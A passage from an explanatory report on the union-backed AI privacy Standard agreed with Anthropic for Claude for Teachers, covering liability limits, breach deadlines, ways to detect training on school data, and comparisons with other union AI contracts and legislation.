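The limit rises only as the district pays. A district that begins paying $5,000 a month in August 2028 would have a limit of $15,000 at the end of October.

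The Standard does not remove this limit, because it refers districts to the remedies "available under its agreement", and the agreement contains the limit. The unions are right that districts can seek damages, but on a free account the arbitration would probably cost more than the district could win. Courts in many states refuse to apply such limits to deliberate wrongdoing. That might help a district if Anthropic had knowingly trained on its data, but it would help less after an ordinary security failure.

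A district could ask for a higher limit on claims about student data when it negotiates its amendment, but the Standard doesn't require Anthropic to agree.

#### What the public-sector addendum changes

The addendum of 28 August 2026 gives public districts several advantages over private schools and individual teachers. It replaces California law with the law of the district's state and removes the requirement to bring court cases in California. It also drops the arbitration clause, but only if the state's law prohibits a public body from agreeing to arbitration. In other states, the clause still requires arbitration in San Francisco.

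The addendum leaves the limit on damages unchanged.

| | Individual teacher | Private school | Public district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing law | California | California | Its own state |
| Claim for damages | Arbitration in San Francisco | Arbitration in San Francisco | The same, unless state law prohibits it |
| Limit on damages with a free account | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Request for a court order | California courts | California courts | No fixed location |
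| Duty to defend Anthropic against claims over uploaded data | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless state law prohibits it |

### Teachers

A teacher on a district account is a user, not a party to the contract. If Anthropic trained a model on her lesson plans, the right to act would belong to her district. She could also report the matter to her union. The AFT can ask for a court order or revoke Anthropic's participation, but she could not compel it to do either.

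A teacher who opened her own account may have a contract with Anthropic under the K-12 terms. She can claim up to $100 through arbitration or ask a California court for an order, even if she works at a public school in another state.

She could owe much more than she can claim. If someone sues Anthropic over data she uploaded, the K-12 terms require her, as the customer, to defend the company and pay the judgment, and the limit on liability does not apply to this duty. If she uploaded a pupil's disability records without permission and the family sued Anthropic, she might, in theory, have to pay the whole award. She would not have to pay to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of contract. Anthropic has a matching duty to customers, but it covers only intellectual property claims over "paid use", so it does not help a teacher with a free account.

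Anthropic seems very unlikely to demand this money from a schoolteacher, given the likely publicity. A teacher who lacks authority from her district still has financial and legal reasons to keep identifiable records out of an individual account.

### Parents

The Standard gives parents no right to sue. They can ask the district to enforce its contract, or they can complain to the Department of Education about the school. In New York, they can also cite the state's student privacy law in a complaint.

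Unlike her child's school, a parent never accepted the K-12 terms. If she sues Anthropic directly, the arbitration clause and the $100 limit probably do not bind her, as long as her claim does not depend on the contract. However, she would have difficulty finding a law that gives her a claim.

In Common Dreams' report on the Microsoft deal, Josh Golin of Fairplay argued that legislators should already have passed industry-wide standards that attorneys general could enforce. Such legislation would address the weakness in parents' position better than another contract would, because an attorney general can act for every family in a state, including those whose district never asked for the Standard, without having to prove that each one lost money.

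### Detecting a breach of the training ban

Because districts cannot inspect Anthropic's training data, they depend on other kinds of evidence, most of which the Standard requires:

| Evidence | Who can obtain it | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates and audit reports | The Academy, and districts on request | Poor controls on access to data | Which data went into a particular model |
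| Annual test by hired hackers | The Academy, and districts on request under Anthropic's own terms | Ways for outsiders to break in | Misuse by employees with permission to see the data |
| Annual signed statement | The Academy, on request | What the company knows and admits | A violation that management has not discovered |
| Records of safety processing | The Academy | Data that the company kept too long or used too broadly | Training that the company never recorded as safety work |
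| Trust page | Anyone | Known security incidents affecting schools | Misuse inside the company |

#### Certificates

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated on 23 July 2026, reports that the company has ISO 42001 certification for managing AI systems. Microsoft does not expect to have this certification until the end of 2027. The hub does not specify whether the certificate covers Claude for Teachers, which had launched nine days before the update. An auditor for this certificate might check that Anthropic has a procedure for approving training data, but would be unlikely to search the data for a pupil's essay.

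#### The signed statement

Each year, if the Academy asks, a senior officer must sign a plain-language statement that the company did not train on Covered Data outside the safety exception. This makes the officer personally responsible and gives the Academy a document to show a judge if the statement proves false. But the officer depends on what employees report. If an engineer copied the wrong folder into a training set and nobody noticed, an honest officer would sign a false statement.

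The statement goes to the Academy. A district that wants its own should ask for one in its amendment.

#### Records and logs

The rule on safety records requires the company, "upon request", to "maintain appropriate records" of how it uses data under the safety exception. Taken literally, this means the company doesn't have to start keeping records until somebody asks. The drafters probably meant that the company must show its records on request, but the Academy can avoid the problem by asking now.

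Access logs might be more useful. Anthropic must record every time its staff access Covered Data, including who did it, when, and what they did. A log could show an engineer copying thousands of school conversations to a system used for training. But Anthropic only has to keep the logs for 180 days. If the engineer copied the data on 4 January 2027, Anthropic could delete the entry on 3 July, and a model trained on the data might not appear until the autumn.

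#### Audits by a district

A district has the right to audit Anthropic, but it usually has to pay the company's reasonable costs as well as its own. The two sides must agree on the scope of the audit in advance. The district may use the results only to meet its own regulatory requirements or to confirm that Anthropic is complying with the agreement, so it may not be allowed to share them with the Academy or other districts.

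Few districts have the money or the specialists to audit training data. Several districts could hire the same auditor, but each would need Anthropic to agree, and the limits on using the results could make them hard to combine.

#### A test from outside

A district could also try a method that researchers use to detect memorised data. It would put an invented sentence, such as a strange fact about a fictional school, into several conversations and later ask a new Claude model to complete it. A correct completion would be strong evidence that the model was trained on those conversations, provided that the sentence had appeared nowhere else. Failure to complete it would prove little, because models do not memorise most of their training data. The method also would not detect benchmarking, which does not directly train the model.

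That leaves employees as the most likely source of evidence. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, staff can raise concerns in a general forum, and the company has a policy against retaliation. Its anonymous channel is specifically for suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks from AI. An engineer who saw school essays in a test set might therefore have to report the problem under her own name.

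### Notice of a security breach

A company's first notice to a school under the Standard may be incomplete, but it must identify what the company is still investigating. The company must then send updates and cooperate with regulators.

The Standard's 72 hours can start with a reasonable suspicion, but the 48 hours in Anthropic's data processing agreement start only with an actual breach. Which deadline comes first therefore depends on how quickly Anthropic can confirm its suspicions. Suppose it notices unusual access to school data at 4 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027:

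- If the breach is obvious at once, the data processing agreement requires notice by 4 p.m. on Sunday and the Standard by 4 p.m. on Monday.
- If Anthropic only suspects a breach on Friday and confirms it at 10 a.m. on Monday, the Standard still requires notice by 4 p.m. on Monday. The data processing agreement allows until 10 a.m. on Wednesday.

The Standard defines the "AI Provider" to include its contractors and subprocessors, so the 72 hours may start when a contractor discovers a breach. If a hosting company discovers an intrusion on Friday but does not tell Anthropic until Tuesday, the deadline may already have passed. Anthropic would probably reply that it cannot report a breach it does not know about. The definition gives Anthropic a reason to require fast reporting from its contractors.

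The duty covers breaches of Covered Data, which does not include everything a company knows about a school. If hackers took district administrators' phone numbers from a sales database, it is doubtful whether those numbers would count, because the administrators did not generate them by using the educational product. Anthropic's data processing agreement has a similar gap, since it protects only personal information submitted through the service. State law might still require notice, depending on what the hackers took.

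Families learn of a breach from the school, not from Anthropic, so a district needs an up-to-date contact address in its account and someone who reads messages on weekends. If the notice goes to a technology director who has left, Anthropic may have met its deadline even though families haven't been told.

### Deadlines and the right to leave

The main deadlines depend on whether the agreement took effect in October, when the parties probably signed it, or on the day of the announcement:

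| Duty | Counted from 22 October 2026 | Counted from 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the protections available to districts that ask | 20 January 2027 | 8 February 2027 |
| Publish the guide and answers for families | 20 January 2027 | 8 February 2027 |
| Agree the details of the Academy's own account | 20 January 2027 | 8 February 2027 |
| Fund the equity study | 22 October 2027 | 10 November 2027 |
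| Renew the agreement in writing or let it end | 22 October 2028 | 10 November 2028 |

The company must update its trust page at least every three months. Every year, it must have outsiders test its security and must show the Academy that its certificates are current. It must also review the family materials with the Academy.

The company may leave before the two-year term ends by giving 60 days' written notice, without stating a reason. A company could sign, announce the agreement and give notice on the same day, and its participation would end a month before it had to offer the protections to any district. Doing this would damage Anthropic's reputation with schools, and nothing suggests that it intends to. A company is more likely to leave after a dispute, before the Academy can revoke its participation. The Academy could still announce that the company had left, but could no longer threaten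 revocation.

If Anthropic left, it would still be permanently banned from training on Covered Data or selling it. A district that had already added the protections to its own contract should keep them for as long as that contract lasts, because it is a separate agreement. Districts have good reason to ask for the protections early, because they could no longer rely on the Standard to obtain them after Anthropic left.

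The K-12 terms also let Anthropic end the district's own contract on 30 days' notice without a reason. The public-sector addendum forbids this for "ordering documents", the forms a district uses to buy a service. It is unclear whether a free account has such a document, so a district using a free account should ask Anthropic to confirm that the ban applies.

### The deployment checklist

The Standard ends with a 25-step checklist. The Academy's privacy officer must complete it before the Academy uses a product with real data or turns on a materially new feature. Districts are not bound by it, but can use it as a model. The steps fall into six stages:

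- Steps 1 to 3 deal with paperwork. The Academy signs the agreement, lists the approved product and its uses, and checks the company's certificates.
- Steps 4 to 10 concern data. The Academy confirms what the company collects, where it stores the data and which contractors can see them. It then sets the rules for deletion, memory and consent.
- Steps 11 to 14 cover settings and security. The Academy restricts the product by grade and age, reviews the security evidence and tries out the administrative tools.
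- Steps 15 to 18 concern the AI itself, including its known failures, its response to a pupil in crisis and its ability to take actions for students.
- Steps 19 to 23 prepare people. The Academy approves the notices for families, checks accessibility, and trains teachers.
- Steps 24 and 25 prepare for trouble. The Academy tests whether it can export its data and leave, and decides who will respond in the first 72 hours after a breach.

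A separate list of ten tasks follows for each later year, starting with the signed statement on training.

The most valuable steps require testing instead of promises. Under step 13, the Academy itself tests the tools for deletion, export and logs. A district could do the same in an afternoon by creating a conversation about a fictional pupil, exporting it, deleting it and asking Anthropic for written confirmation of the deletion, which the Standard requires on request. This would not prove that every backup had been deleted, but the district would learn whether the controls work before it uploaded a real child's records.

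Some steps, such as disabling agents for students, matter little for Claude for Teachers because students cannot use it. The full list would still be a lot of work for a small district where one person runs all the technology. Such a district could start with the deletion settings, the export test and the breach contacts, and ask the Academy to share its findings on the rest. The Standard does not require the Academy to publish its completed checklist, but much of the work would be the same for every district using the same product.

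## Teachers' unions bargaining directly with an AI company

US teachers' unions normally bargain with the school districts that employ their members. Here, a body led by two unions made a contract with Anthropic, a company that supplies those districts. Anthropic had no legal duty to negotiate with the unions, but a single contract with it can reach schools in every state.

### How it differs from collective bargaining

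The National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on union bargaining, does not cover public employers, so each state decides whether and how its public-school teachers may bargain. New York's Taylor Law requires districts to negotiate in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions, but forbids teachers from striking. North Carolina bars public bodies from signing collective agreements with unions.

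Even in states with bargaining rights, the choice of classroom software is often a management decision, so the union may be able to bargain only over the effects, such as extra work or lost jobs. One university memorandum in *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026), a collection from the American Association of University Professors, similarly limits discussions to AI's impact on certain terms of employment, namely its use to replace or automate employees' professional judgment. If a union wanted to bargain over how Anthropic trains Claude, a district could answer that it has to bargain only over the effects, and that it doesn't control the training anyway.

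The Academy avoided these limits by going to the supplier, but it also gave up the legal tools that unions have against an employer:

| | Teachers' contract with a district | The agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to negotiate | Yes, in states with bargaining laws | None |
| Subjects | Mainly pay, hours and working conditions | Anything both sides accept |
| Pressure if talks fail | Often state mediation, and a legal strike in about a dozen states | Bad publicity, or advice to teachers to avoid the product |
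| Who benefits | Every employee in the bargaining unit | Districts that ask for the terms |
| A teacher's complaint | A grievance, which often ends with a neutral arbitrator | No procedure for teachers |
| After the contract expires | In New York, the old terms continue until the next contract | The Standard ends unless both sides renew it, though some data duties continue |

The last row will matter in autumn 2028, when Anthropic can decline to renew the agreement. A New York district, by contrast, cannot get out of a clause on AI by waiting for the teachers' contract to expire.

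In exchange, the unions could make the same terms available to far more districts than they could by bargaining with each one. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, so winning the same privacy rule in all of them would take thousands of separate negotiations. Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic, "any school district" can request the terms, including one in North Carolina, where teachers have no right to bargain.

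### What gave each side leverage

The unions' main asset was their access to teachers, because a recommendation from a teacher's own union is harder for a company to obtain than advertising. According to the chronology *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*, Microsoft expected the Academy's 400,000 trainees to reach more than 7.2 million students. The AFT had also shown that it could promote a product when it made a deal with NewsGuard in 2022 and offered teachers and students free use of the company's browser extension, which helps users recognise misinformation.

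The union could also draw public attention to a company's refusal. When Microsoft signed in September, Weingarten named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies she hoped would follow, K-12 Dive reported. If either company had refused, it would have had to explain to schools why it would not accept terms that Microsoft had accepted.

It is harder to judge how much Anthropic wants to enter schools. In Cognitive Resonance, Benjamin Riley wrote that the company had built its success on selling to businesses and that there was "very little money to be made" in education. The company's education team says it has no revenue goals. If both are right, Anthropic could have stayed out of schools without losing much money, which would have weakened the unions' position. But the company also gave up little in its main concession, because it had already promised not to train on teachers' conversations.

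Public pressure probably helped. By September, New York City and Los Angeles had restricted students' use of AI, and the AFT's state affiliate in New York had adopted a framework similar to Weingarten's, according to the AFT. An NBC poll cited by Common Dreams found that more than 80 per cent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. School technology leaders had also criticised Anthropic's July launch, and on the day Microsoft's deal became public, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at the industry's race to build superhuman systems. The unions' approval may therefore have mattered more to Anthropic in October than in July, though there is no direct evidence that it signed for this reason.

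This leverage is greatest over a company that wants the unions' help, but even then they cannot compel it to agree. OpenAI promised the Academy 20 times as much as Anthropic's first-year contribution and still has not announced that it will sign. Google is not a founding partner of the Academy and was not part of the negotiations.

Teachers' pension funds could become another source of pressure. Sparks reported that AFT delegates voted in July 2026 to align members' pension investments with the union's goals. However, the examples in her report are companies that privatise public jobs or oppose collective bargaining, not companies with poor privacy terms.

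### The Hollywood contracts

Hollywood's unions won their best-known AI terms from employers by going on strike in 2023. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118. AI was one of several issues in both strikes, along with pay.

The writers' 2023 contract allows studios to use AI but forbids them from requiring writers to use it. A producer who gives a writer a chatbot's draft to rewrite must disclose where it came from and cannot use it to reduce the writer's fee or credit. The actors' contract requires consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of a performer. Video game performers won similar protections in July 2025, after a strike that began almost a year earlier.

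These terms address the danger that an employer will use AI to do a worker's job for less money, a danger the Standard hardly covers.

The teachers obtained stronger terms on AI training than the writers did. The writers' contract does not ban using scripts to train AI. It only preserves the union's right to argue that such training is prohibited. The Academy obtained a ban from the company that trains the model. But Anthropic had already given up training on school data, whereas Hollywood scripts are valuable property that studios may want to license.

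Hollywood's unions also have stronger ways to enforce their rights. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees private-sector bargaining, over an AI voice for Darth Vader in the game *Fortnite*. The union argued that the employer had replaced performers' work without bargaining first. No labour agency would hear a similar complaint from the Academy, because Anthropic does not employ the teachers.

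SAG-AFTRA contracted directly with AI companies before the AFT did. In 2024 it reached agreements with Replica Studios and Narrativ, two companies that work with synthetic voices, on consent and pay for performers who license their voices. Union members could refuse to license the voices those companies needed. Anthropic needs teachers mainly as users, so the equivalent for teachers is to stop using Claude.

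### Teachers' contracts with their employers

Local teachers' unions have begun to seek protections like Hollywood's. AFT's *Bargaining for the future* describes how the St Paul local, which won AI job protections from its district, asked Rob Weil for help and received "pages and pages and pages" of suggested wording. Weil is a director at the AFT and also the chief executive of the Academy, which is funded by AI companies.

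Other unions have found employers less willing. Education Week reported that contract talks in Ithaca, New York, broke down in the summer of 2025, partly because teachers wanted to bar the district from replacing staff with generative AI. In June 2026, Seattle's teachers' union proposed requiring the district to get the union's written agreement before using AI that would "eliminate, reduce, or replace" members' work. The union's *Artificial Intelligence Proposal* (2026) defines AI broadly enough to include any automated process for tasks that typically require human intelligence, so a district could reasonably worry that it covers ordinary scheduling software.

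Some universities have also signed terms on AI. A toolkit that the AFT (2026) published in May lists a memorandum at Eastern Illinois University that forbids the university to eliminate union-represented positions through layoffs. The memorandum also says AI will support employees' expertise rather than replace it. Oregon State University agreed to a joint committee on generative AI and faculty working conditions, which is a weaker term because a committee can discuss a problem without having the power to stop it. Another university in the AAUP collection agreed not to use AI to reproduce a union member's voice or likeness.

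Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how little a union may get when an employer resists. It records that the university rejected the union's proposed contract language. The university may use AI "in its sole discretion", and the union may raise concerns in a committee.

These contracts protect jobs better than the Standard does, but they cannot control what happens to data on Anthropic's servers. A local union could combine the two approaches by asking its district to buy AI products only from companies that accept the Standard, and to add its terms to every purchase. Some districts might refuse to bargain over purchasing, but the Standard does not prevent them from agreeing. If a district agreed and then ignored its promise, teachers could file a grievance, although they still could not take Anthropic to arbitration.

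### The National Education Association

The National Education Association (NEA), the largest US teachers' union with 2.8 million members, has put its effort into policy, legislation and bargaining with employers. In July 2025 its delegates voted to develop model contract language on job protection, data collection, ethical AI policies and staff training. Several of its college unions have since negotiated terms on AI, according to NEA's *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed*. Deborah Williams, the lead negotiator for faculty at Johnson County Community College in Kansas, argued there that unions should develop wording before problems arise.

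A year later, delegates backed legislation to protect students' data, especially where schools use AI in security systems. They referred two other proposals to a committee rather than immediately adopting age limits like the AFT's, according to NEA's convention newspaper, *ratoday* (2026). One would have opposed student-facing AI through second grade and social companion chatbots for children under 16, and would have required educators to lead and supervise AI use in every grade. The other opposed individual screen use in the youngest grades.

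The Massachusetts Teachers Association, an NEA affiliate, has gone further and wants to keep AI out of public education until people fully understand the risks. Its campaign toolkit for its 117,000 members, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026), includes sample bargaining demands and resolutions that local school committees could pass to stop students from using AI.

The toolkit also contains sample requests for information. Under most bargaining laws, an employer must give the union information relevant to negotiations, so a local can ask its district which AI products it has bought and on what terms. Even a union that refuses to work with AI companies can use these requests to find out what they sell to schools. Anthropic, by contrast, owes the Academy only the documents listed in their contract.

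### Legislation

A law can bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement. Josh Golin of Fairplay wants a law that both individuals and state attorneys general can enforce in court.

Congress has made little progress. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to do more to protect young users, passed the Senate in 2024 but has stalled since its reintroduction in 2025, according to Gioino. The unions have also had to defend states' right to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but President Trump has continued to press for limits on state laws.

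Some states have already passed narrower laws. Illinois has barred community colleges from using AI in place of a human instructor since January 2026, which is close to what the Ithaca teachers sought through bargaining. A California law on companion chatbots took effect the same month. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people harmed by violations sue for at least $1,000 for each one. The Standard bans companion features in educational products but gives a harmed child no right to sue.

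### The companies help fund the Academy

Critics inside and outside the union argue that the AFT cannot police companies that pay for its training. The anonymous chronology urges the union to refuse such money. It also notes that minutes of the AFT's Executive Council are not public, so members cannot tell how involved the council was in approving the partnerships.

In *An Uncomfortable Union*, Cherkin and Champney argue more broadly that nobody can use AI ethically, because companies build the models on plagiarised work and a few powerful firms receive the benefits. On this view, better contract terms, including a well-drafted training ban in the Standard, would not make the partnership acceptable.

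The AFT replies that the partnership gives teachers a say, and that the companies have kept out of the curriculum, as Weingarten told Education Week in May. The union's conduct partly supports this. In July 2026, while it was still negotiating with the companies, its delegates voted to campaign for a tax on AI developers and for AI protections in labour contracts. The agreement also places real restrictions on Anthropic.

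That does not remove the conflict of interest. American labour law generally forbids private employers to pay a union that represents their employees, with exceptions that include jointly run training funds. The rule probably does not apply here, because the AFT does not represent the AI companies' staff. But the concern behind it, that people who depend on a company's money may hesitate to accuse it, still applies.

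Microsoft's contribution shows how unequal this dependence can be. Its $12.5 million is more than half of the Academy's announced budget but about 0.3 per cent of Microsoft's programme to train people in AI, which is worth more than $4 billion according to reporting cited in the chronology. The Academy's conflict of interest is therefore greater with Microsoft than with Anthropic. Publishing the funding contracts would help outsiders judge this conflict. So would a rule that people who do not depend on the Academy's budget decide whether a company has broken the Standard.

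### The agreement may help sell the product

The Standard describes itself as a "seal of excellence" and asks companies to encourage school districts to adopt it. Anthropic's sales staff can therefore mention the unions' approval when discussing Claude for Teachers with a district. When the product came out in July, Riley sarcastically praised Weingarten for taking a strong stand against it, then quoted her statement that the union was working with Anthropic on a "Gold Standard" for safety and privacy.

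In the AFT's defence, this endorsement has conditions. The union advertised earlier products, such as NewsGuard and GPTZero, without publishing comparable data terms. It can now withdraw a company's right to use the seal, which gives the company a reason to comply that a one-time recommendation would not.

The seal could easily lead a superintendent to mistake a privacy agreement for a recommendation of the product's teaching value. The preamble calls participating companies' AI "responsible, trustworthy, and education-centered", but the Standard requires no evidence that students learn more. The Academy could prevent this confusion by stating beside every use of the seal that it covers data, safety and oversight, not educational results.

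The approval might also discourage criticism. A local union that finds Claude's lesson plans poor may find it harder to persuade its district to drop the product if the national union has approved it. The AFT can reduce that risk by publishing the problems its trainers find as well as the companies' own materials.

### Private contracts may weaken the case for law

Golin warned in September that the Microsoft agreement could "hoodwink policymakers" into thinking that legislation restricting AI in schools was unnecessary. He also objected that it leaves schools to enforce the terms. He thinks regulators should do this and that schools are not equipped to. The Anthropic agreement has the same structure, so the objection applies to it too.

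The AFT answers that it still wants legislation. Weingarten called the Microsoft agreement "a very important first step" and told Sparks that the union would "keep fighting" for federal and state standards. In November she said she hoped the safeguards would one day be "embedded in law", Modan reported.

Her answer covers the AFT's own intentions but not Golin's fear about how legislators will react. A company could tell a state senate committee that a new law would duplicate duties it has already accepted. The unions could reply that if Microsoft and Anthropic can meet the Standard, a law requiring every company to meet it is practical. Both arguments are plausible, and it is too early to know which will persuade legislators.

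The AFT could strengthen its case by drafting a bill from the Standard and asking both companies to support it. A company that praised the agreement but opposed the bill would be easy to criticise. The bill should also cover what the contract leaves out, particularly general-purpose products and rights for parents.

### Parents and students had no seat

The Standard promises on its title page to protect students, families and educators, but only the Academy and the company are parties to it. The AFT claimed in the headline of its September release that the agreement "Hands Parents and Educators Control". This considerably exaggerates parents' control, because the Standard gives them information about the products but no power to refuse their use.

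The unions can fairly reply that teachers and families often want the same things. Neither wants a company to train on a child's essay, and Mulgrew wanted teachers to be able to reassure parents that this wouldn't happen. Families also have some influence through elected school boards, which can decide whether a district uses the product and whether it asks for the Standard.

But teachers' and parents' interests sometimes differ. A teacher may want Claude to remember all year which pupils struggle with fractions, because this saves her time, while a parent may prefer that the company delete the record every evening. A union represents its members, so it would be unreasonable to expect its negotiators to give parents' wishes equal weight.

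Groups that represent parents and disabled students could have a formal role when the agreement comes up for renewal. They could propose changes before the negotiations and comment on the draft. This would take more time, and the groups might disagree, but the unions would then have a stronger claim to speak for families.

### What other unions could copy

Another union could reuse much of the agreement's design without a national training academy. It could publish a common text, invite several suppliers to sign it, and let employers add the terms to their own contracts. It could also protect both workers' data and that of the people they serve, as the Standard does for teachers and students.

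Healthcare is a promising field for similar agreements because the AFT also represents nurses. Suppose a hospital buys software that records nurses' conversations with patients and writes the notes. An agreement with the supplier could bar it from training on those recordings, while the nurses' own contract could stop the hospital from using them to discipline staff. Weingarten has already said that HIPAA, the health privacy law, was written without AI in mind, as was FERPA.

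Other parts of this case are harder to reproduce. Teachers often choose their own digital tools, so companies try to win them over individually. Warehouse workers rarely choose the software that sets their pace, so its maker needs their employer's approval rather than theirs and would have little reason to sign an agreement with their union. Public concern about children also gave the AFT support that a union of insurance clerks, for example, might not attract.

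The AFT had also entered a partnership funded by the companies before it made its demands. A union that refuses company money would need another source of influence, such as a boycott by its members or support from large customers.

No other union appears to have announced a similar agreement by early December 2026. The AFT's ideas have spread more through campaigns and contract proposals than through deals with suppliers. The most important union to follow the AFT would be the NEA, which has about a million more members. If the NEA negotiated a separate standard, companies could choose whichever was easier to meet. If it joined the existing one, it could ask for changes in return, and a company that rejected the standard would be refusing both of the country's largest teachers' unions.
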